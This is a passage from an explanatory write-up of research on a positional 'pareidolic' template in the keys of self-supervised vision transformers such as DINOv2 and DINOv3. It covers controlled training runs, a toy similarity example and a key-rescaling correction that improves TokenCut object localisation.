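Lin and colleagues measured κ in 24 models from 11 families. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.24 in models trained with only an image-level loss and from 0.48 to 0.96 in those with a patch-level loss, including MAE at 0.67. In both groups κ reached about 0.72 a third of the way through the network, then fell in the image-level models and stayed high in the others. But only four of the 24 models were in the image-level group, and released models differ in many ways besides their loss. Registers also seem to matter, since the Large DINOv2 scored 0.78 without them and 0.56 with them.

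To isolate the effect of the loss, the researchers trained two Small transformers from scratch for 100 epochs on 100 ImageNet classes. One used DINO's image-level loss, and the other added iBOT's patch-level loss. Both had the same architecture, data order, augmentations, schedule and seed. The last block of the model with the patch-level loss became strongly pareidolic within ten epochs, while the other model's index stayed far lower throughout training.

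A second pair of runs tested the reverse by training the released iBOT model for another 20,000 steps, one with its full loss and one with only the image-level part. Removing the patch-level loss made the last block far less pareidolic within the first 10,000 steps.

Each of these four training runs was done once. The pair trained from scratch shared a seed, which removes one source of difference within the pair but doesn't show how much the result would vary with other seeds. The clear gap among the 24 released models makes it unlikely that chance produced the difference in κ. The smaller differences between the paired runs are less certain. In the pair trained from scratch, for example, the patch-level loss raised nearest-neighbour classification accuracy from 66.3% to 69.7% and lowered success at finding objects by 5.6 points.

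The pairs differ in masking as well as in the loss. The run with the patch-level loss hid parts of the student's images, and the image-level run trained from scratch did not. A third run, with hidden patches but no patch-level loss, would separate the effect of masking from that of the loss.

The reason the patch-level loss has this effect is less certain. Lin and colleagues suggest that predicting hidden patches teaches the network strong priors about what a patch should contain, which then appear even when the image contains nothing. Alternatively, position may become more useful because the network has only a hidden patch's position and surroundings to predict it from. Huang and colleagues' theory doesn't predict a positional template in the keys. In their model, attention from a hidden patch uses that patch's position to find the right content, and attention based on the positions of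 both patches stays close to zero.

### How the template misleads a map

Suppose each key has two parts, one for a wave that runs from left to right and one for content, where 1 means bird and −1 means water. A patch on the kingfisher's left side has the key (3, 1), a patch on its right side has (−3, 1), and a patch of water on the left has (3, −1). The cosine similarity between the two bird patches is −0.8, while the left bird patch and the water have a similarity of 0.8. A similarity map drawn from the bird's left side would highlight the water beside it and leave out the rest of the bird. Making the wave ten times weaker changes the similarities to 0.83 for the two bird patches and −0.83 for the left bird patch and the water.

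Lin and colleagues did the same to real keys. They scaled each direction vⱼ of the pareidolic subspace by

αⱼ = √(median variance of the other directions / variance along vⱼ)

with both variances measured on a single noise image. They then ran TokenCut, which links patches with similar keys and splits the image into two groups to find an object. The table shows how often the resulting box was correct on PASCAL VOC 2007.

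| Keys | DINOv2, Base | DINOv3, Base |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.7% | 42.5% |
| Pareidolic subspace scaled down | 65.4% | 68.1% |
| The same number of random directions scaled down | 39.9% | 42.6% |

The original DINO scored 68.7%, and the corrected DINOv3 scored nearly as high. DINOv3's keys had therefore contained the information about objects before the correction. Without the correction, the DINOv2 and DINOv3 models often drew a box that missed the object, ran along two borders and covered at least 40% of the image. This happened on 34% to 58% of the photographs, depending on the model, and the correction reduced it to 3% to 17%. On 50 images of pure noise, the uncorrected DINOv3 produced the same box every time.

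Lin and colleagues also tested the reverse intervention. When they added DINOv3's template to DINO's keys at about the share of variance it has in DINOv3, DINO's success rate fell to DINOv3's level. Adding the template with its values shuffled across the patches lowered it just as much. The drop therefore depends on how much of the variance is unrelated to content, and the pattern's smooth shape mainly makes it easy to detect.

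None of this shows that the template affects the models' own outputs. A linear classifier and a linear segmentation model each performed as well on DINOv3 with the correction as without it, but a trained linear layer can undo a rescaling of its inputs. The template could be strongly linked to the objective and still have little effect on a classifier's output.

The main experiments compare patch keys with one another and do not involve [CLS] attention maps. But keys also enter the attention formula, and in a supplementary test Lin and colleagues recomputed the last block's [CLS] attention with the corrected keys. They drew a box around the largest connected region among the patches that held 60% of the attention. The share of correct boxes rose from 14.4% to 48.8% for DINOv2 and from 24.0% to 49.6% for DINOv3. The corrected maps locate objects better, but they are not more faithful, because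 the model computed its output with the original keys. The uncorrected map, including the template, shows what the [CLS] token attended to.
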